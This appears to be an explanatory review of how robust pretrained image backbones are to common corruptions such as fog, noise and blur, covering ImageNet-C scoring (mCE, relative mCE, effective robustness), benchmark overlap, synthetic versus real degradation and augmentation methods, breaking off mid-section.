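# Robustness of pretrained visual representations to common corruptions, and its transfer to downstream tasks

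## Pretrained image models, corrupted images and the question of transfer

A pretrained image model is a neural network trained on a large collection of images before it is adapted to a particular task. To adapt it, developers add the parts the task needs and train the result on a smaller set of images from that task. Most training images are sharp and well lit, but in use, sensor noise in low light, camera shake, fog and file compression often degrade images. Researchers call such changes common corruptions. They leave the content of an image recognisable, and they are not chosen by an attacker. Some pretrained networks are much more robust to them than others, and a practical question is whether that robustness survives when developers adapt the network to a new task.

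*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested how fog affects Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time that draws a box around each object and names it. Its features came from ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers trained the detector on street scenes in clear weather and tested it on the same kind of scene with realistic simulated fog. On clean images, its average precision (AP, a score from 0 to 100 for how well boxes and names match the correct ones) was 36.4. It fell to 30.2 in light fog, 25.1 in medium fog and 18.7 in the densest fog, about half the clean score.

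Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise, the scattered wrong pixels that bit errors can cause, drastically reduced the detector's performance even though it alters only a few pixels. The detector performed better under fog and brightness changes, which alter the whole image but preserve its local structure.

Real fog appears much milder. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on photographs from real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The detectors' scores were 50 to 63 per cent lower at night than in clear weather, but at most 3 per cent lower in fog. The fog figure is somewhat doubtful because the foggy photographs come from a different dataset, so the scenes changed along with the weather. The score also gives four object classes equal weight, although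 the fog set contains only 23 buses. All five detectors did at least as well on those buses as on buses in clear weather, which hides a loss of 9 to 13 per cent on pedestrians. Simulated corruption keeps the scenes the same, since every corrupted image has a clean version, but it only approximates real fog.

### Representations and ways of reusing them

The backbone is the part of the network that developers reuse across tasks. It turns an image $x$ into numerical features, which form the image's representation. For classification, the backbone can output one vector for the whole image, often called an embedding. Detection and segmentation require information about location, so for these tasks the backbone outputs a grid of vectors. A second component, the head, turns the features into a prediction. If $\phi$ is the backbone and $h$ is the head, the complete model is $f(x) = h(\phi(x))$.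 A corruption does damage when it moves $\phi(x)$ far enough to change the output of $h$.

Linear probing freezes the pretrained backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features. A nearest-neighbour classifier requires no training on those features. It stores the features of the labelled training images and lets the closest ones vote on each new image. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) found that 20 neighbours worked well in almost all cases. They liked the method because the results of both linear probing and fine-tuning varied considerably with the learning rate.

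For detection and segmentation, developers can also freeze the backbone and train a larger, task-specific head. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, call this fixed-feature transfer. Full fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, is more common and generally gives better accuracy.

Linear probing and full fine-tuning can rank the same backbones differently. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported ImageNet accuracy of 73.5 per cent with a linear probe and 84.9 per cent with full fine-tuning of the same pretrained network. When they varied the depth of the decoder, which they discarded after pretraining, linear-probe accuracy ranged from 65.5 to 73.5 per cent, while fine-tuned accuracy stayed within half a point.

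Freezing the backbone preserves whatever robust features it had, although a new head trained on clean images may still rely on the fragile ones. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the robust features, as Yamada and Otani point out, because a loss computed on clean images does not reward keeping them.

Besides ImageNet, three datasets recur as destinations in transfer experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes.
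- COCO has everyday scenes with boxes and outlines for 80 categories of object. Its AP score averages over stricter and looser demands on how closely a predicted box must overlap the true one.
- ADE20K has 20,210 training and 2,000 validation images for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to one of 150 classes. The usual score is mean intersection-over-union: the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes.

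### Kinds of pretraining

**Supervised pretraining** is the oldest method. People label the images, the network learns to predict the labels, and developers then discard the final classification layer and keep the rest. In *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), Goldblum, Souri and colleagues compared publicly available backbones in more than 1,500 training runs, and supervised networks still took most of the top places. They attributed this to the supervised networks often having been trained on larger datasets. At equal dataset size, the self-supervised networks did better.

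**Contrastive learning** dispenses with labels. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the computer makes two altered views of each of $N$ images by random cropping, colour distortion and Gaussian blur. The network must then pick out, for each view, its partner among the other $2N-1$. If $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the output vectors for two views of one image, the loss is

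$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how heavily the most similar wrong candidates count. The loss falls as partners move together and strangers move apart. Many strangers help, and SimCLR gets them from very large batches. MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, keeps a queue of vectors from earlier batches instead. A second, slowly changing copy of the network computes those vectors, so that old and new ones stay comparable.

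**Self-distillation** trains a student network to match the outputs of a teacher network, without contrasting each image with other images. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, the student sees large and small crops of an image, while the teacher sees only the large crops. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Both networks could end up producing the same output for every image, so DINO shifts and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent that.

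The altered views matter a great deal for corruption tests because SimCLR and DINO both train a network to give similar features to blurred and unblurred views, and researchers then test such networks on blur. The test blurs, such as motion blur, usually differ from the Gaussian blur used in training, but they are related. Experimenters also cannot simply give every method the same alterations, because the same change can help one method and hurt another. Chen and colleagues found that strong colour distortion plus blur, compared with weak distortion alone, raised SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy from 59.6 to 64.5 per cent but lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0 to 75.4 per cent.

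**Masked reconstruction** trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image. The masked autoencoder (MAE) of He, Chen and colleagues uses a vision transformer, an architecture that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Training hides a random 75 per cent of the patches. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a small decoder predicts the missing pixels, with the squared error on the hidden patches as the loss. After training, the decoder is discarded and the encoder becomes the backbone. MAE works with cropping as its only augmentation, and adding colour distortion made it slightly worse. A comparison of MAE with DINO on blurred images therefore reflects differences in both training objective and augmentation.

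**Image-text pretraining** trains a model on images paired with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million such pairs. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and a contrastive loss pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its caption. The trained model can then classify images without further training, known as zero-shot classification, by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of candidate class names. Because people wrote the captions, CLIP is not purely self-supervised, and *TIPSv2* (2026) describes its text as weak supervision. *EA-Swin* (2026) notes that captions may miss fine spatial and low-level visual detail.

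Recent backbones combine these training methods. DINOv2 adds a masked-patch objective to self-distillation. *PoseBench* (2026) explains that EVA-02 reconstructs the features of a frozen CLIP model rather than pixels, as MAE does. A model trained this way can learn indirectly from the captions used to train CLIP. RADIO, one of the encoders in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026), distils several pretrained models into a single backbone.

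### Average case and worst case

Much of the early literature used "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separated two ideas. Let $f$ be a classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of images $x$ with labels $y$, and $C$ a set of corruptions. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

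In words: draw a corruption, apply it to the test images, record the accuracy, and average over corruptions. Ideally each corruption counts as often as it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so benchmarks usually weight every type equally. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small budget. The minimum replaces the average, so only the most damaging change within the budget counts. Read literally, the formula applies one $\delta$ to all images. In the usual attack, the adversary picks a new $\delta$ for each image, which is harder to withstand.

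A robustness guarantee within a small perturbation budget and an average accuracy across corruptions cannot substitute for each other. Dense fog changes pixels far beyond any small budget, so the guarantee does not cover it. The average can hide very low accuracy on one corruption. For example, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy on fourteen corruptions and 20 per cent on a fifteenth still averages about 85 per cent.

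### Three questions that run together

"This backbone is robust" can be an answer to any of these:

1. Is the backbone robust on its pretraining task?
2. Is the adapted model robust on the new task?
3. Did pretraining cause that robustness?

Robustness on the pretraining task is easy to measure for a supervised ImageNet network by corrupting the ImageNet test images and counting the errors. MAE is pretrained to fill in missing patches, a task that has no classification accuracy. Researchers therefore train an ImageNet classifier on top of MAE, so the measured robustness depends partly on that classifier.

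Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured robustness by embedding many versions of an image, from clean to badly distorted, and finding the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. A radius of 0 means that distortion doesn't change the embedding. They tested six CLIP and DINOv2 models on nine kinds of distortion and judged the models generally non-robust. Average downstream accuracy was roughly a linear function of the radius, which makes the radius a useful predictor. However, a large radius doesn't always mean lower accuracy, because the downstream head may ignore the direction in which the embedding moves.

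Robustness on a downstream task depends heavily on the dataset. Averaged over fifteen corruptions, the Faster R-CNN of Michaelis and colleagues kept 60 per cent of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, which has fairly simple photographs and was scored with a more lenient metric. With the same detector design and backbone, it kept 50 per cent on COCO and 33 per cent on street scenes with many small objects. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in newer detectors that accept free-text object names. Under heavy pixelation, these detectors kept almost twice as large a share of their performance on a benchmark of large, isolated objects as on COCO. A high figure on one downstream dataset may therefore be due more to the photographs than to the backbone.

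The hardest question is why some backbones are more robust than others, because published backbones differ in so many ways at once. Among the models listed in *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026), for example, MAE was trained on ImageNet, OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) on about two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion images. If DINOv3 outperforms MAE on foggy images, the reason may be its training objective or its data. The optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, may also matter. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found better accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images after a change of optimiser.

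A convincing test of transfer changes only the pretraining. Michaelis and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, giving the same detector a backbone pretrained either on ImageNet alone or on ImageNet plus copies of its images restyled with the textures of paintings. Adding the copies raised the share of performance that the detector kept on corrupted images from 57.4 to 64.2 per cent on PASCAL VOC, and from 48.7 to 51.4 per cent on COCO. Pretraining can therefore affect downstream robustness, by an amount that varies with the task.

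Two results from 2026 suggest that how a backbone was pretrained often matters little for robustness on downstream tasks. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of performance, whatever their pretraining strategy. But much of the variation was in the detectors' own pretraining, on up to 18 datasets, so the effect of the backbone's original training remains largely untested. *MoPET* (2026) compared CLIP, DINO and DINOv3 backbones on corrupted medical images and found no pair whose accuracy losses differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. This does not show that the backbones are equally robust, because the overall test for a difference was narrowly significant at the conventional threshold ($p = 0.046$).

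## ImageNet-C: how a corruption benchmark is built and scored

Comparisons like these depend on how researchers corrupt the images and how they condense the resulting errors into one score. Most of them borrow both from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and applied fifteen types of corruption by algorithm, each at five severities. That gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups:

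- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom (a camera moving quickly towards its subject).
- Weather: snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or squeezing small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Severity 1 can be barely visible, while severity 5 can nearly destroy the image. Real corruptions also vary at a fixed strength, so the algorithms include some randomness where possible. For example, each fog image gets its own cloud pattern.

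Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noise score also reflects a little compression. This is harmless when everyone tests on the same files, but a researcher who regenerates the corruptions without saving them as JPEGs tests on slightly different images.

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how networks handle corruptions absent from their training. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore said that researchers should not train networks on its fifteen corruption types, and asked anyone who did to state it clearly. They supplied four extra types for tuning methods, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. They allowed training with other distortions, such as uniform noise.

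SimCLR and DINO train with Gaussian blur. The benchmark's rules allow this because Gaussian blur is one of the four development corruptions, but a good blur score for such a network is weaker evidence of general robustness than a good fog score.

### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error is

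$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and mCE is the mean of the fifteen corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Take ResNet-50, with a clean error of 23.9 per cent. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's error averages 88.6 per cent over the five severities. ResNet-50's corruption error there is 80, so its own error is about $0.80 \times 88.6 = 70.9$ per cent. Its corruption errors add up to 245 for the three noises, 322 for the four blurs, 276 for the four weather types and 310 for the four digital ones, so their mean is

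$$\frac{245+322+276+310}{15} \approx 76.9$$

The published mCE is 76.7, and the small difference comes from rounding in the individual values.

mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's, so ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 does not mean that it misclassifies 76.7 per cent of corrupted images. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 61 per cent, or 39 per cent accuracy. AlexNet's average error is about 79 per cent, so multiplying an mCE by 0.79 gives a rough error rate. *From Semantics to Pixels* (2026), which compares pretraining methods related to MAE, wrongly treats 100 minus mCE as an accuracy and averages it with true accuracies from other test sets. MAE's mCE is 51.7, so the paper uses 48.3 in the average, but MAE's accuracy on corrupted images is probably nearer 59 per cent.

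Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives some corruption types more weight than others. mCE averages the fifteen ratios equally, but AlexNet's error is 56.5 per cent under brightness changes and 92.3 per cent under impulse noise. A change of one percentage point in a model's error on brightness therefore moves mCE about 1.6 times as much as the same change on impulse noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that any baseline would work, and later benchmarks have used different ones. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on handwritten Tamil characters, divides a model's errors by those of VGG16-BN, a convolutional network newer than AlexNet. Scores with different baselines cannot be ranked together, because a stronger baseline gives a worse score for the same errors. The small network MnasNet scored 1.85 on *uTHCD-C*, or 185 on the usual scale, despite a clean accuracy above 97 per cent.

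### Had networks become more robust?

By mCE, progress after AlexNet was steady: 93.5 for VGG-11, 84.7 for ResNet-18 and 76.7 for ResNet-50. But these networks also made fewer errors on clean images, and a network that is better at everything will be better on fog too. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much the error rises above its clean level:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

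The paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, but only the version with them reproduces its numbers. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises from 23.9 to 70.9 per cent, or 47.0 points, and AlexNet's rises from 43.5 to 88.6 per cent, or 45.1 points. The ratio of ResNet-50's increase to AlexNet's is 104 per cent. Averaged over all fifteen corruption types, ResNet-50's relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, while VGG-11's is 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

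That conclusion depends on subtraction being the right way to remove the effect of clean accuracy. Low clean accuracy limits how many points a network can lose. AlexNet had only 56.5 points to lose, and it lost most of them under noise. AlexNet keeps about 37 per cent of its clean accuracy under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps about 51 per cent, which looks like a real improvement.

Relative mCE is also unstable for corruptions that barely raise AlexNet's error, because it divides by that increase. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17.2 points, so SqueezeNet, a compact network, gets a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG compression.

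Still, relative mCE can show improvements that clean accuracy does not. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer the outputs of earlier ones, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6 against 23.9 per cent) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative mCE (92.8). The large ResNeXt-101 has an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. Some networks of 2019 therefore did better than AlexNet under corruption by both scores.

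A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures stability using short sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. Noise frames have no natural order, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead. The flip rate is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over ten types of change.

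ResNet-18 changed its prediction in 15.6 per cent of pairs of neighbouring frames when the image was gradually rescaled. Its mFR was 72.8, worse than VGG-19's 66.9, although its mCE was better. Flip rate measures stability rather than accuracy under corruption, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer for every frame has a flip rate of zero.

### Detection, segmentation and effective robustness

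Detectors do not have a simple error rate, so Michaelis and colleagues averaged the task's usual score $P$ instead, over the same fifteen corruptions and five severities:

$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two other measures are mean performance under corruption and rPC, the share of clean performance that remains under corruption. Yamada and Otani reported the relative drop, $1-\mathrm{rPC}$, which has no units, so they could compare a loss of ImageNet accuracy with a loss of detection AP. Relative drop compares a model's performance under corruption with its own clean score, whereas the similarly named relative mCE compares the model's rise in error with AlexNet's.

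In object detection, a bigger backbone improved robustness to corruption more than a more elaborate head did. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 36.3 AP on clean COCO images and 18.2 on corrupted ones. Replacing the backbone with the bigger ResNeXt-101 raised these scores to 41.3 and 23.4, a gain of about five points on both. Keeping ResNet-50 but using a more elaborate head, Cascade R-CNN, raised the clean score almost as much, to 40.4, but the corrupted score only to 20.1. Michaelis and colleagues inferred that a better head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. That makes the backbone the natural part to improve for robustness, at least in convolutional detectors of 2019.

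A gain in rPC can come partly from a higher score on clean images. In these rows, the bigger backbone raised rPC from 50.2 to 56.6 per cent, even though both detectors lost about 18 points of AP under corruption.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) adapted the ImageNet-C formulas to segmentation. It replaced the error with $D = 1 - \text{mIoU}$, where mIoU is mean intersection-over-union, and divided by the $D$ of a reference segmentation network to get a score called corruption degradation. A relative version subtracts $D$ on clean images. For noise, it counted only the first three severities.

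Effective robustness handles clean accuracy differently. Researchers take a collection of reference models, plot accuracy on shifted images against clean accuracy, and fit a curve $\beta$. The effective robustness of a new model is its distance above the curve:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A positive value means the model does better on shifted images than models with the same clean accuracy usually do. The value depends on which reference models were used to fit the curve, and it is unreliable for a model more accurate than all of them, because the curve must be extrapolated beyond the data.

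### How two models can swap places

In an invented example, model A correctly classifies 80 per cent of clean images and 60 per cent of corrupted ones, and model B 60 and 50 per cent. A reference network's error rises from 40 per cent on clean images to 80 per cent on corrupted ones, and ordinary models lose 15 points of accuracy on corrupted images, whatever their clean accuracy.

| Measure | A | B | Better | Practical question |
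|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 60% | 50% | A | Which model makes fewer mistakes in bad conditions? |
| Error relative to the reference (as in mCE) | 50 | 62.5 | A | The same, allowing for how hard each corruption is |
| Rise in error relative to the reference (as in relative mCE) | 50 | 25 | B | How many extra mistakes will bad conditions bring? |
| Relative drop | 25% | 17% | B | What share of its normal performance will a system lose? |
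| Effective robustness | −5 | +5 | B | Did the training method add robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts? |

A is the better choice for deployment. If a share $p$ of the images is corrupted, A's accuracy is $80-20p$ and B's is $60-10p$, so A is more accurate for every possible $p$. B's smaller loss doesn't help someone who only needs correct answers. Even a classifier that gives every image the same label has a relative drop of zero.

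B is more interesting for someone studying why robustness arises, but the effective robustness values in the last row could easily change. If ordinary models with A's clean accuracy scored 55 per cent on corrupted images, and those with B's scored 48, effective robustness would be +5 for A and +2 for B.

Such reversals occur in practice. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about images under 49 types of corruption. Qwen models, which have high clean accuracy, tended to have better mCE, while InternVL3.5 did better on a relative measure that compares the accuracy each model loses under corruption with the accuracy it gains from seeing the image at all.

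A paper on robustness transfer leaves out too much if it reports only one of these numbers. If it reports both clean and corrupted performance, readers can calculate the absolute loss and the relative drop.

### Weighting and overlap

One argument for averaging over many corruption types is that a fix for one can make others worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard denoising method to images before classifying them, the mCE of ResNet-50 rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the denoiser also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. This harm might not have shown up in a benchmark with only noise corruptions.

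But fifteen types are not fifteen independent tests. Three are noises and four are blurs, and a method that helps with one noise may collect credit for all three. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this directly. They trained identical networks, one with corruption $c_1$ in its training images ($m_1$), one with $c_2$ ($m_2$), and a standard one with neither. Let $R^m_c$ be network $m$'s accuracy under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The overlapping score is

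$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption, divided by the benefit of training on the tested corruption. If the standard network keeps 40 per cent of its accuracy under $c_2$, the network trained on $c_2$ keeps 80 per cent, and the one trained on $c_1$ keeps 60 per cent, the first fraction is $20/40 = 0.5$. A score of 1 means training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means training on one doesn't help with the other.

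On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the noise corruptions overlapped strongly with one another. Corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG) also overlapped significantly. The pattern was nearly the same for two architectures.

Laugros and colleagues then split ImageNet-C's corruptions into two groups, the eight types with the most overlap (noises, blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. Four ResNet-50 networks trained for robustness all improved more on the first group. ANT, which trains on noise, improved most unevenly. Its mean corruption error was 21 points below the standard network's on the first group and 5 points below on the second.

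This affects rankings. ANT scored 60 on the first group and 68 on the second, while AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple image operations, scored 66 and 65. ANT ranks above AugMix when the first group carries more than a third of the weight, and in ImageNet-C it carries eight fifteenths. Laugros and colleagues call such a benchmark unbalanced, but a heavy weight on noise may be appropriate for some uses, such as a camera that works in the dark.

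They also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C fails to cover and found two that have no overlap with it. One masks the edges of the image, and the other places a plain square in it. Three of the four robust networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better on the masked edges and no differently on the square. Both corruptions hide parts of the image rather than degrade it, so one could reasonably treat them as a separate problem. Still, these results show that a good mCE does not guarantee robustness to corruptions outside the fifteen types.

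Newer experiments suggest that this overlap has limits. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on either blurred or noisy images improved its accuracy on new images with the same corruption, but neither helped nor harmed its accuracy on the other. This fits poorly with the 2021 experiment, which found broad overlap between corruptions that damage texture. However, the training differed greatly. The 2026 experiment used brief fine-tuning on 10,000 images, while the 2021 experiment used full training with half of every batch corrupted.

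*AR2* (2025) repaired networks for one corruption at a time and checked the effect on the other fourteen. On ImageNet-C, robustness held steady or improved in 138 of the 210 pairs of repaired and unrepaired corruptions, and got worse in the other 72.

### Synthetic and real degradation

Synthetic corruptions are popular in transfer research because, as Yamada and Otani explain, an algorithm can apply them to the images of any task, whereas most other robustness tests for ImageNet consist of images that suit only ImageNet classification. But synthetic corruptions sacrifice some realism. Kamann and Rother thought those in ImageNet-C were not realistic enough, so they added noise that is stronger in dark areas, blur computed from simulated lenses, and geometric distortion.

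Their best DeepLabv3+ segmentation network scored 78.6 on clean street scenes, 60.4 under Gaussian blur and 76.4 under the lens blur. It scored 14.9 with Gaussian noise and 50.2 with the camera-like noise. The strengths of the ImageNet-C corruptions and their replacements were not matched, so these gaps don't prove that ImageNet-C exaggerates the drop in real use. They do mean that the drop on synthetic images is a poor predictor of it.

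Synthetic tests could still rank models correctly. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They compared the models' scores under the fifteen synthetic corruptions, at severity 3, with their scores on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The correlation was 0.759 on average. For individual conditions it varied widely:

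| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

Agnihotri and colleagues consider the average correlation strong enough to make synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy, which seems too generous. They correlated the models' scores rather than how far those scores dropped from clear conditions, and a model that segments clear scenes well will tend to score well on both tests. The correlation supports using synthetic corruptions to choose among quite different models, but it is much weaker evidence that a method which improves the synthetic score will help in real weather.

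A more direct test of the second claim gave discouraging results. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that keeps and varies the parts of a network's early layers that respond most stably to corruption. The six segmentation networks tested on both synthetic and real data gained 3.0 to 6.3 points on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images. On ACDC, which contains real images, four of the six changed by no more than 0.3 points, including Mask2Former, which had the largest synthetic gain but lost 0.2 points on ACDC. The other two gained 1.6 and 3.8 points.

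### Successors and recent scores

Most later benchmarks keep the recipe and change the images:

- CIFAR-10-C applies the corruptions to the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and Dietterich released it along with ImageNet-C.
- COCO-C, PASCAL-C and Cityscapes-C are the detection sets of Michaelis and colleagues, who adapted the corruptions to images of any size.
- ADE20K-C does the same for segmentation. Kamann and Rother corrupted ADE20K in 2019, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested a wide range of newer segmentation models on it. Larger models generally did better.
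- 3D Common Corruptions adds twelve types that use the geometry of the scene, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance.

Two other benchmarks change the corruptions to test whether progress on the original fifteen generalizes. ImageNet-C-bar has ten new types, and LAION-C is designed to test models trained on web-scale data.

Scores with the same name are not always comparable. Kamann and Rother used up to nineteen corruption types and dropped the strongest noise, while Agnihotri and colleagues used fifteen types at one severity. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) averages over all the types in CIFAR-10-C, including the extra ones, and uses the original fifteen only for comparison with published results.

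Recent ImageNet-C results for networks trained only on ImageNet images are well below the original ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7. Yang and colleagues lowered the mCE of ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, from 53.6 to 50.7. *From Semantics to Pixels* reports mCEs between 47.5 and 51.7 for four mid-sized vision transformers. The lowest came from MFM, a pretraining method that works on the frequencies in an image. The paper's own method scored 48.8, using extra information from masks that outline the objects in the training images.

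ResNet-50 has improved too, but it remains far behind. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that its early layers respond more stably to corruption at the start of training than at the end. Partway through training, they reset those layers to an earlier state and then changed them only slowly. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 43.1 per cent. With stronger augmentation, accuracy reached 46.5 per cent, which corresponds to an mCE of roughly 68.

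*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) reported an mCE of 31.4 without extra data, which is better than all of these newer results. Its network was pretrained as a masked autoencoder, then fine-tuned on adversarially altered images rebuilt from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. Model size may account for some of the gap, since the 2026 figures come from mid-sized networks and ResNet-50.

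## ImageNet-C-bar: whether robustness from data augmentation extends to new corruptions

Many of the large gains on ImageNet-C have come from data augmentation, which changes training images at random so that a network learns to ignore the changes. Yang and colleagues still called it a dominant approach in 2026. Under ImageNet-C's rules, researchers should not train on its fifteen corruptions, so augmentation methods use other changes. How strongly a better score suggests that a network can handle new corruptions depends on how different those changes are from the test corruptions.

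### Four augmentation methods

AugMix comes from a 2019 paper of the same name by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues. It applies a short random chain of simple operations, such as rotating or shifting, to each of three copies of an image, then overlays the results with random weights and blends in the original. An extra loss term penalises the network when its predictions differ between the original and two such mixtures.

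In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which uses neural networks to distort training images. It passes each image through an image compressor and a super-resolution network while randomly disturbing those networks' weights and internal signals. The classifier then trains on both the distorted and the clean images.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained two networks against each other, a method they called adversarial noise training (ANT). A small generator learns which noise of a fixed strength causes the most classification errors, while the classifier learns to classify the noisy images correctly. In one version the noise is independent at every pixel, and in another it can form small patterns across neighbouring pixels.

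*PRIME* (Modas, Rade et al., 2021) replaces hand-picked operations with three broad families of random transformations: filters, smooth displacements of pixels, and colour curves. Within each family, it aims for the most varied distribution possible at a given strength and smoothness. It then chains the transformations and overlays the resulting images, much as AugMix does.

Modas and colleagues compared three of these methods on ResNet-50. The standard network's mCE was 76.7. AugMix lowered it to 65.3, DeepAugment to 60.4, PRIME to 57.5, and DeepAugment combined with PRIME to 51.3. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the standard network's in every case. These results are for ImageNet, before transfer to another task.

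### Similar without being identical

AugMix excludes all noise and blur, as well as changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, to follow the benchmark's rules. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argued in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that such exclusions may not be enough.

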